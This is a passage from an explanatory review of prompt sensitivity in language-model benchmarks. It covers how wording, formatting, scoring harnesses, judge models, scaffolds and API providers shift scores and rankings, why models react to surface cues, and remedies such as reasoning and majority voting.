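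The same problem affects the 63% in Brittlebench, since some of its benchmarks are small too. That figure also counts any change in order, even a swap of two nearly equal models. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers Spearman's coefficient to 0.94 and Kendall's tau to 0.87. A ranking of 34 models could contain 20 such swaps and still have a Kendall's tau of 0.93. Lunardi and colleagues would describe that ranking as largely preserved, while Romanou and colleagues would count it as changed.

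*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) describes an earlier finding that adding weak models to a multi-task benchmark can change the order of the other models on its leaderboard. This can happen when a leaderboard combines ranks or win rates instead of scores, as HELM Lite does.

The studies are therefore compatible. Rewording rarely moves a weak model past a much stronger one, but changes of layout, padding or option order often reorder models that are a few points apart. A rank correlation over dozens of models is of little use for choosing between two models with similar scores. It is more useful to measure how often each one scores higher across the wordings that users are likely to type.

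## How much of the variation comes from scoring and test software?

Some of the measured prompt sensitivity may come from scoring errors. A new prompt changes how a model phrases its replies, and test software can mark a correct answer wrong when it appears in an unexpected form. The studies of wording and formatting treat a changed score as a sign that the model's answers changed, so they would count these errors as prompt sensitivity.

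Let *aⱼ* be the share of replies under prompt *j* that are correct, *mⱼ* the share that are correct but marked wrong, and *fⱼ* the share that are wrong but marked correct. The score is then

*sⱼ* = *aⱼ* − *mⱼ* + *fⱼ*

A strict harness that misses the same share of answers under every prompt lowers all the scores but creates no spread. A harness creates spurious spread when *mⱼ* or *fⱼ* differs between prompts.

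*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports an apparent 38.5-point drop in accuracy that came from a parsing error. The researchers were testing whether a misleading hint in the prompt would cause wrong answers. In a run on synthetic data, the harness marked 154 of 400 replies correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. Every reply marked wrong contained the correct answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had asked for. The parser, the part of the harness that reads answers, had kept the marker as part of the answer. Once the researchers deleted the marker, all 800 replies were correct. The hint had changed how often the model added the marker but had not changed its answers.

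### Ways to read a multiple-choice answer

A harness can compare the probabilities of the option letters, compare the probabilities of the full answer texts, search a written reply for a pattern, or have another model judge the reply.

Comparing answer letters takes little compute, but the harness has to compare the right tokens. After "Answer:", the space before the letter can be part of the prompt or part of the letter's token. Widely used harnesses differ on this, so *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested both conventions on 15 models. Joining the space to the letter raised every model's MMLU score, by up to 2.5 points, and raised Qwen 2.5 72B's HellaSwag score by more than 11 points. It also changed which model led on MMLU, with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 0.4 points ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B under one convention and 0.6 points behind under the other.

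This method also returns a score when the model is about to write something other than a permitted answer. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, used a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice item and asks how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, Qwen3-4B gave a probability of almost 1 to "A", its answer to the quoted item, and about five in a trillion to the five numbers combined. Once rescaled to add up to 1, those five probabilities look like an ordinary forecast. Across three Qwen models, the forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which items a reader would get right. Guo and colleagues propose checking the permitted answers' total probability before rescaling.

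A harness that compares full answer texts can correct for how probable each option is without the question, as HELM's adjusted method does. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* similarly measures how much the question changes each option's probability.

Extracting an answer from a written reply is only as reliable as the pattern used to find it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* applied three extraction rules to the same replies to mathematics problems. A strict rule that looked for a marked final answer found 1,159 correct answers, and taking the last number in each reply found 1,192. A looser set of patterns found only 720, because it often picked up an intermediate result. *ABCD* (2026) adapts MMLU-Pro's two patterns, adds two more and keeps the random choice as a last resort.

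A judge model receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches the correct answer. It can accept "B", "(b)" and "carbon dioxide" as the same answer, but it uses more compute and makes its own errors. *Promptception* (2025) reduces the compute by using a judge only when pattern matching finds no valid letter in the reply.

The scoring rule has to suit the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with five prompts. Under four of the prompts the models averaged 79.6%. When the remaining prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the average fell to 14.2%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The harness looked first at the opening character of the reply, and reasoning tends to open with a word such as "The" or "Let". (By the same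 rule, a reply that opened with "Based on" would count as B.)

Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" raised the average to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to each reply and having the model choose one letter raised it to 80.8%. Nearly all of the 65-point drop therefore came from the scoring rule.

### What changes when a judge does the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. They tested four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran the models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, always taking the most probable token.

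The rigid scoring method varied by benchmark. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, it compared the probabilities of the options. On NarrativeQA, it measured word overlap, which gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years". On MATH, a set of competition problems, it extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the models' written replies. Only Gemini scored the sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, which had no rigid method.

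With rigid scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. The paper gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so the true figure may be 1.7. Scores for two older models also varied less with the judge, so the effect isn't limited to recent models.

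Rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between rankings under different templates, with the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rigid scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

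Hua and colleagues emphasize the judge's correlations for all seven models, which are higher, at 0.90 for GPQA Diamond. But the rigid method ranked only the four open-weight models on that benchmark, and the judge's correlation for those four is 0.50. Adding the three commercial models probably raises the correlation because they are much stronger, as with the wide gaps between models in the paraphrase studies. The order of the four similar models on GPQA Diamond still depended heavily on the template, even with the judge.

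The MATH result suggests that a judge isn't essential, since a careful set of rules was just as stable. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, switching to the judge also meant that the models wrote replies instead of having their option probabilities compared. Five of the 12 templates ask for a reply in a form such as "I have chosen option" followed by the choice. A model that follows this instruction would not start with an option letter, so comparing the letters' probabilities at the start of the reply would repeat the mistake that Guo and colleagues describe. A good pattern applied to the written replies might have brought much of the same improvement.

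Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the replies were either all correct or all wrong, which the team read as evidence that templates hardly matter. But whether the model was right depended on the template for the other 27%, and for 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions. The experiment is good evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates swings in average scores. It doesn't show that models answer individual questions consistently, which is what Brittlebench's brittleness score measures.

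### Problems with judges

The students and the judge agreed closely overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). Kappa was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed least with one another. A judge is most useful for free-text answers, but the right verdict on them is also the least clear.

The choice of judge can also affect measured sensitivity. On ARC-Challenge, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates when it judged its own replies and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

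Some judges are too lenient. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), a judge accepted more than half of the answers that exact matching had rejected, for every type of answer except dates. Many of those answers deserved credit, but the judge was more lenient than people about answers that named a person's job. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) found that apologetic wording alone could skew judges' preferences by up to 98% in safety evaluations, and that larger judges weren't consistently more resistant. This gives only a slight reason to doubt the judge that Hua and colleagues used, because it compared replies with known answers, which leaves less room for such bias than choosing the safer of two replies.

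A judge also has a prompt, and its wording may affect the verdict. *JudgeSense*, by Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, introduces a benchmark that tests whether judges give the same verdict when their instructions are reworded. The harness can also misread the judge's reply. Guo and colleagues found that 27 of 131 judge configurations in OpenCompass, a widely used harness, quote a lettered item and then take the first A or B in the judge's reply as its verdict.

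### When a format error is a real error

When a prompt asks for the letter alone and the model replies "The answer is B", a person reading the reply doesn't mind, but a program that expects a single letter may stop working. If the reply is meant for such a program, a judge that accepts it hides a fault that the user would experience.

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured accuracy separately from the share of replies from which the test software could extract an answer. Four models answered questions from seven benchmarks in five output formats, including JSON. The difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats averaged 76 points for Phi-4 but only 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

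When asked for JSON without extra formatting, Phi-4 started 85.3% of its replies with a code-block marker. The harness could extract an answer from only 2.8% of the JSON replies, and Phi-4's accuracy was 0.7%. These figures are almost no evidence of what Phi-4 knows, but they would matter to a company that feeds replies straight into a database. The company could remove the markers with a line of code or restrict the model to tokens that form valid JSON, so it needs to know the extraction rate and the accuracy separately.

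Mehta's figures may overstate the problem, because the harness cut off every reply after 24 tokens and one format required reasoning before the answer, which seldom fits in that space. A similar limit may explain the most extreme result in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study, a spread of 91.6 points for a DeepSeek reasoning model on film reviews. The harness stopped most replies after 32 tokens, possibly before the model had reached an answer.

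Format errors still occur in the strongest models' output. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on linguistics puzzles and compared their answers with the key line by line, so one missing line could make all the later answers count as wrong. Light repairs to the format raised Claude Opus from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2 from 30.5 to 45.0. Models with clean output gained nothing, so the ranking without repairs partly reflected formatting.

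### Libraries, scaffolds and providers

The rest of the test software can also affect scores. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compares how four software libraries administer GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. The libraries use different instructions, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

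Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences between the settings and saw similar variation when it repeated a single setting. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless attributed this range to the configuration. A score of 77% from a single run on 198 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about six points either way. The lack of significant differences fits Epoch AI's view that prompts usually have little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests.

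Tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, depend more on the software. A scaffold is the program that runs the agent and gives it instructions and tools, such as a way to edit files. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A better file editor helps an agent fix bugs, so the score reflects the model and scaffold together, and the variation is not all measurement error. Epoch AI suggests using one standard scaffold to compare models, and testing the leading commercial products to find out what is currently possible.

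The widest differences came from API providers, the companies that run models and answer requests over the internet. According to *The Decoder*'s description of Epoch AI's charts, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies or cut replies off early. One didn't receive the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

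Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. Under that rule, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 40% if half of its requests still fail. Counting failures this way shows how much a provider can distort a test, but the lower score doesn't measure the model's knowledge of science. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing scores.

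### Do the paraphrases ask the same question?

Even perfect scoring cannot make a comparison between prompts valid if the new wording changes the question. *POSIX* (2024), an early index of prompt sensitivity, therefore covers only variants that preserve the user's intent. This is hard to guarantee in practice. Hua and colleagues had GPT-4o write their templates, and one for NarrativeQA introduces every passage as an excerpt from a mystery or thriller. Another describes it as a tale from "a distant world or magical land". These descriptions are false for most stories and could change how a model interprets the passage.

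Karmakar and Chatterjee's five prompts also differ in more than wording, since one adds three solved examples and another leaves out the explicit instruction. They excluded the prompt that asks for reasoning from their spread because it clashes with the scoring rule, but kept these two. Their spread therefore measures how much scores vary across reasonable prompts, which is only partly due to wording.

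Researchers check paraphrases by hand, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did, or with a model and a sample of human labels, as in Brittlebench. These checks can miss changes in difficulty, such as those that synonyms for technical terms probably caused in Kostić and colleagues' study. A stricter check would be to have people answer both the original and the paraphrase. If they are less accurate on the paraphrase, it is harder, and a similar drop in a model's score is not a sign of brittleness.

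### Settings that a report should disclose

Missing details about how a test was run can make a disagreement between scores impossible to resolve. The reported GPQA Diamond score for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 65%, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that the settings differed but could not identify how, because evaluators often leave out the prompt and temperature. Such gaps seem to be uncommon on this benchmark, since Epoch AI found that most developers' reported GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 were close to its own. That finding is less reassuring for agent tests, where the scaffold adds many more choices.

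To reproduce a score, another team would need the following:

| Part of the test | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Items | benchmark version; number of items attempted; treatment of any left out |
| Prompt | full template; system message (standing instructions sent before the question); solved examples |
| Model settings | exact model version; temperature and other sampling settings; reasoning effort; output limit; number of runs |
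| Scoring | extraction patterns and their order; treatment of unreadable replies and how many there were; judge model and its prompt |
| Agent tests | scaffold and version; tools; computer environment; internet access |
| Access | provider and API; date; retries; treatment of failed requests |

The number of items belongs on the list because evaluations don't always use the full set. OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties.

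Karmakar and Chatterjee also recommend keeping the full text of every reply. They could repair their ARC-Challenge scores only because they had done so. Epoch AI stores the prompt, reply and score for each question on its benchmarking site. Internally, it also links every result to the exact version of the code that produced it. With these records, anyone who doubts a scoring rule can apply a different one to the same replies without running the model again.

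## Why are models sensitive to wording, and does it fade as they improve?

Careful scoring removes some, but not all, of the measured prompt sensitivity. When students marked replies by hand in Hua and colleagues' study, whether the model was right still depended on the template for 27% of the questions. The model always chose its most probable token, so chance explains little of this. Much of the remaining sensitivity probably comes from how the model processes the prompt.

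### Wording as a cue

Developers train language models to predict the next token in large amounts of text, where the form of a passage helps predict what comes next. A letter usually follows a list of lettered options. The same question gets a different sort of answer on a homework forum than in a textbook. A model that ignored such cues would predict worse, so training strengthens its use of them. Deleting a colon from a prompt therefore removes a cue the model has learned to use, even though the question means the same thing to a person.

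If this is right, a model should treat prompts as alike when they share words, even if they differ in meaning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, cites an experiment by Aissi and colleagues in which models' internal representations of prompts clustered by vocabulary rather than meaning. The earlier finding that Flan-T5-11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a correct but unfamiliar one also supports this explanation.

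One simple surface habit is copying, where models tend to give a higher probability to tokens already in the prompt, relevant or not. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang argue in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) that copying can't fully explain why models are sensitive to wording. When they put strings of invented words in front of benchmark questions, the models' answers still changed, even though the strings shared very little vocabulary with the questions or the answers.

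### Paraphrases inside the model

A model converts a prompt into lists of numbers, and each layer of the network replaces these with new ones. The list at the last position of the prompt, called the hidden state, determines the probability of each possible next token. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) ask how much the probability of the correct answer can differ between two prompts with the same meaning.

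Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for the two prompts, and Δ*h* the difference between them. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a smooth function near a point by a straight line. Here it gives

log P(*y* | *h*₁) − log P(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ *g* · Δ*h*

where *y* is the correct answer and *g* is the gradient, which records how fast the log probability changes as each number in *h*₀ changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then sets a ceiling:

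|*g* · Δ*h*| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖

The double bars stand for length. If either length is close to zero, the model must give the correct answer nearly the same probability under both prompts. A model could achieve this by moving paraphrases close together, which would make Δ*h* small.

Liu and Chu conclude that language models move paraphrases apart as they process them, and so have to learn each wording separately. They ran 12 prompt templates on 500 items from each of five datasets, using models with up to four billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, on the ARC Challenge science questions, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. By contrast, an image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer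 together through most of its layers.

However, a high ceiling doesn't prove high sensitivity. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, the gradient is (0.1, 0) and the difference between the prompts is (5, 70). The ceiling is about 7, which allows the answer's probability to change by a factor of more than 1,000. The actual change is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, a factor of 1.65, because most of the difference lies in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. The expansion is also reliable only for small differences, and 70 may be too large. Still, the ceiling correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity based on the models' outputs, which supports the account.

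The contrast with the image classifier is weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu rescaled the classifier's lists to length 1 before measuring distances, and two lists of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 must come from lists they didn't rescale, so part of the growth may be due to the lists getting longer in later layers. In a further experiment, forcing the two hidden states to match at a chosen layer consistently reduced sensitivity. This confirms, as expected, that the difference travels through the hidden state.

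The most useful result for evaluators is that changing the template typically moved these models' raw output scores more than changing the question did. The models are small, though, and some are old (GPT-2 dates from 2019), so the relative effects may differ in current systems.

### Combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, take the model's output apart word by word. They express the model's confidence in the correct answer as log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and measure it again and again with different words masked. For a set of words *S*, the interaction is

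*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*S′*|) · *v*(*S′*)

where the sum runs over all subsets *S′* of *S*, and *v*(*S′*) is the log-odds when only the words in *S′* are visible. Their example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. With invented numbers, suppose the log-odds of the right reading are 0 with both words masked, 0.2 with "green" alone, 0.3 with "hand" alone and 2.0 with both. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.5, the part of the effect that neither word produces by itself. Adding the interactions of all subsets to the log-odds for a fully masked input gives back the model's original log-odds exactly.

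The team then made small changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and recalculated the interactions among the words of the question and its options. When the model's answer changed, about half of the strong interactions switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions switched sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Two prompts can therefore lead to the same answer through quite different sums of interactions.

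Qin and colleagues turned this into a sensitivity score, the average relative change in the strong interactions, and calculated it for 50 open models. Four things lowered it:

- fine-tuning on instructions;
- more parameters;
- a dense architecture, which uses the whole network for every token, where a mixture of experts uses only part of it;
- solved examples in the prompt.

All four mainly steadied interactions among a few words, which were the steadiest to begin with. Interactions among many words stayed unstable.

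The interactions are harder to interpret. For any function, they sum exactly to the output by algebra, so the exact fit is not evidence that a model combines words this way. Qin and colleagues offer better evidence by showing that the top 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduce the output. But the method depends on how the model responds to sentences full of gaps, which are rare in actual use. Hidden instability would matter more to users if it predicted which answers will change under the next rewording.

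### The case that robustness comes with competence

The finding that bigger models are less sensitive fits the hopeful view that sensitivity is a sign a model hasn't yet mastered the task. Five members of the ToRR team defend this view in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026). They start from evidence that different models learn tasks in a similar order. They argue that a model that has learned a task can answer new questions of that kind, so it should also cope with new wordings of the same question.

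One study tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets. Each item appeared in 24 configurations, which varied the wording, the choice and number of solved examples, the temperature, and added noise. A model counted as consistent on an item only if it gave the same answer in all 24. Across combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. The regression slope was 1.05, so ten more points of performance went with about ten more points of consistency.

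This is better evidence than HELM's correlation between accuracy and robustness, because a model can perform poorly and still give consistent outputs. Performance and consistency are still linked at the top of the scale, since a model that is always right must also be consistent.

#### The random baseline

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues check whether high scores alone explain the consistency. Their random baseline is a model that succeeds with the same probability *p* on every item and in every configuration, independently each time. Its chance of 24 successes in a row is *p*²⁴, which is 38% for *p* = 0.96 and under 1% for *p* = 0.8. On the IMDB film reviews, all nine models scored 95% to 97%. The baseline gives a consistency of 33% to 54% for these models, but they reached 81% to 94%.

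The models beat this baseline on every dataset, but the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that all items are equally hard. Suppose a model always classifies 90 of 100 reviews correctly and gets each of the other ten right 60% of the time, depending on the configuration. Its average performance is 96% and its consistency is about 90%, far above the baseline's 38%, yet its classification of each of the ten difficult reviews changes with the configuration. Beating the baseline therefore shows that errors are concentrated on certain items, but not that the model is consistent on those items.

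#### Which comparisons the correlation supports

The six datasets range in difficulty from IMDB, which the models have nearly solved, to GPQA, which is hard for them. That range probably accounts for much of the 92.4%. Within a single dataset, performance predicted consistency less well. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in performance but were 78% and 56% consistent, respectively. With 100 items, a 22-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. On IMDB, models within about two points of each other in performance differed by up to 13 points in consistency.

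Performance is therefore a good guide to which tasks models handle reliably, but a much weaker guide to which of two good models is more consistent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models are ready for use on older, easier tasks. That needs a qualification, since the least consistent model on IMDB changed its answer at least once on 19 of 100 reviews. They also conclude that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness separately, which goes too far for anyone choosing between models.

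The evidence is also limited to classification tasks, where it is easy to tell whether two answers agree. The results might differ for free text, such as summaries. The team tested no closed models because of the cost.

### Steady averages, unsteady answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's individual answers stay the same when its average score does. They placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before each question. These words contain no information about the question, so adding them counts as a meaning-preserving perturbation, although it changes the question's context rather than its wording. They used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects).

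For question *i*, let Δ*ᵢ* be the model's average probability of a correct answer with the irrelevant text minus its probability without it. The team reports the ordinary average of Δ*ᵢ*, which is the change in accuracy, and the average of |Δ*ᵢ*|, which they call instability. Gains on some questions can't cancel losses on others in the instability score. They also report the average loss on the 10% of questions with the largest losses.

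Chance alone could produce instability, because taking the absolute value makes every random difference positive. Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using each of ten texts twice. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 answers would differ by about 13 points on average, even if the extra text had no effect. They estimated this noise by drawing random samples from the answers without extra text, and subtracted it from both measures. The table shows the corrected results on MMLU-Pro for five of their eight models. Gemini ran at its lowest reasoning setting and the others without reasoning.

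| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has twice the instability of GPT-5.5, although the two models are almost equally accurate. Its accuracy alone would suggest that irrelevant text does not affect it. For each model, most of the change came from a minority of questions. The tenth that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together accounted for 88.3% of it.

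Meaningless text changed accuracy in some cases, raising Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score on GPQA Diamond by 8.5 points and lowering DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on SimpleQA by 5.9. A gain is no more reassuring than a loss here, because the gain may disappear with different meaningless text.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the changes had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, so a developer can't find the fragile questions by testing someone else's model. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected than clear ones. The size of a change correlated modestly (0.21) with the model's uncertainty, meaning how close to 50% its chance of a correct answer was without the extra text. Uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt.

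#### Instability during training

Zhang and colleagues also followed OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from every stage of training. Instability grew during the first stage, when the model was learning to predict text and its accuracy was rising. Part of that growth in instability is unavoidable, since a model that guesses has no knowledge for irrelevant text to disturb. But instability rose again in later stages, when the developers trained the model to follow instructions and give preferred answers.

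Google's Gemma 4 12B showed the same pattern. The instruction-trained version scored 78.5% on MMLU, compared with 58.5% for the basic version. But its instability was also higher, at 8.4 points compared with 6.7, and its loss on the worst tenth was 40.7 points compared with 24.5. A model can therefore become less stable on a task even as it gets better at it.

This seems to contradict the finding by Qin and colleagues that fine-tuning on instructions lowers sensitivity, but the two studies changed and measured different things. Qin and colleagues altered the template and measured relative changes in interactions, while Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text and measured absolute changes in the probability of the right answer. Training on instructions might get a model used to different templates without teaching it to ignore irrelevant text. It might also make the model's probabilities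 more extreme, so that any switch of answer would change the probability of the right answer more.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

If competence made models robust, they should fail least often on questions that almost anyone can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on such questions. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind, has 544 closely related prompts grouped in families of four. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

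The usual score, pass@1, is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@4 requires at least one of four attempts to succeed, and pass⁴ requires all four to succeed. The family versions extend these rules to the related prompts. A model therefore gets credit under family pass⁴ only if it solves a task consistently across both repeated runs and related prompts.

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass⁴, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. This means they could solve every family, but not consistently.

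A drop of this size can occur without any special weakness. If a model answers 97% of prompts correctly and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ ≈ 88.5% of the time, which is less than three points above the observed average.

But the measure seems to require more than one correct answer to each of the four prompts in a family. If it required only that, a model with 96% on single attempts would fail at most 16% of families, even if every error fell in a different one. Its family score would be at least 84%, or 82% allowing for rounding, as long as both scores weight all prompts equally. But one of the five models scored 80.5%. If the rule were four correct runs on each prompt, or 16 correct answers per family, independent errors at 97% accuracy would give a family score of 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%. An average of 85.8% would then mean that failures cluster heavily in certain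 families and leave most unaffected.

The gap between 97% and 85.8% reflects chance, changes of wording and small differences between tasks, so it is not a measure of prompt sensitivity. Comparing pass⁴ on single prompts with family pass⁴ would come closer to isolating the effect of the variants.

Kelly and colleagues also chose their easy questions to expose failures. They started each family from a seed prompt that at least one of five current models had failed at least once in four attempts, and they looked for failures that would strike people as absurd. This makes the benchmark good at finding weak spots, but a model's score on it underestimates how reliable the model is on everyday questions. The remaining failures also had little to do with language, since 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks.

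### Rarer changes, larger share

The studies measure different things, which accounts for most of the disagreement. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ask how many items change at all, while Brittlebench's brittleness score gives the prompt's share of the variance. As a model improves, items can change less often while that share goes up. Here are two invented models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
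|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 95% |
| Total variance | 0.240 | 0.0475 |
| Prompt part | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Brittleness score | 25% | 42% |
| Chance that two random prompts differ in correctness | 12% | 4% |

The last row is twice the prompt part, because two random prompts produce one right and one wrong answer with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the share of prompts under which the model solves item *i*. The stronger model's results change a third as often, but it has so few consistent failures that the prompt accounts for a larger share of what remains.

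In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues found that commercial models had lower total variance than open-weight models, but the prompt still accounted for more than a quarter of the commercial models' variance. They take this as evidence against the idea that scale will eliminate brittleness. The result is also compatible with the view that changes become rarer as models improve, since the prompt accounts for only part of an already smaller variance.

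Increasing size alone doesn't guarantee that a model becomes less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh reports that, in an older study, Cao and colleagues found that the standard deviation across prompts rose from 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2's chat model to 15.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version, while average performance also rose.

The most plausible reading is that sensitivity fades on tasks a model has nearly mastered and persists on tasks near the limit of its ability. Zhang and colleagues found a weak link between a model's uncertainty and changes in its output, which offers some support for this. Users may still notice little improvement overall, because they give better models harder work.

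Rare changes also add up over many steps. If each of 50 steps in an automated task has a 1% chance of a harmful change, and any one of them ruins the task, about 39% of attempts will fail, even though average accuracy per step is 99%.

### How much reasoning helps

Romanou and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought prompting protects Claude Opus 4.5 against three damaging perturbations (typos, dropped function words and extra spaces) on the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Reasoning corrected about 2.4 answers for every new error it introduced, but it reduced the average drop under the perturbations only from 2.79 points to 2.38, or about 15%. (The paper gives 17%, which is the 0.41-point reduction divided by 2.38 rather than 2.79.) GPT-5, used as a grader, also rated the written reasoning lower on perturbed questions.

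Reasoning helped more against irrelevant text. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst tenth from 19.7 to 6.4. The gains were smaller on SimpleQA, where instability fell from 3.1 to 1.7 points and the loss on the worst tenth from 11.8 to 7.6. For GPT-5.4, most of the benefit came from switching reasoning on at a low setting. Going from medium to high didn't reduce the loss on the worst tenth any further.

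The kind of error probably explains much of the difference. Typos and missing words damage the question itself, and a model that misreads it will reason carefully about the wrong problem. Irrelevant text leaves the question intact, and on MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the errors it introduced in GPT-5.4's answers were calculation slips, which a model can avoid by writing out the steps. At the high reasoning setting, these slips had almost disappeared, and the typical remaining failures were solving the wrong problem and applying the wrong rule. SimpleQA asks for facts, such as birth dates, that a model can't work out by reasoning if it doesn't remember them.

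### Other remedies

Some methods reduce sensitivity to wording without changing the model. An evaluator can estimate the model's bias towards certain answers by giving it an empty question, such as "N/A", and then correct for it. Software can search for a prompt that works better, or the user can ask in several wordings and combine the answers. Sadrieh points out that users have to repeat these methods for every new task or question, and that the sensitivity comes back as soon as they stop.

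Taking a majority vote across wordings makes a model's answers more consistent, but not always more accurate. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question under five wordings, with an independent 70% chance of being correct under each. The majority is then right about 84% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so voting makes the model more consistently wrong. Searching for a single best prompt also has a limit. In Sadrieh's experiments, one template was rarely the best or the worst for all items, and the interaction between template and item accounted for 54% of the variability on average.

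Other methods change how the model is trained. The simplest trains it on many wordings of each instruction. More elaborate methods also penalise the model when two wordings produce different answer probabilities, or when its internal representations of them are far apart. The penalty on representations targets the dispersion that Liu and Chu describe.

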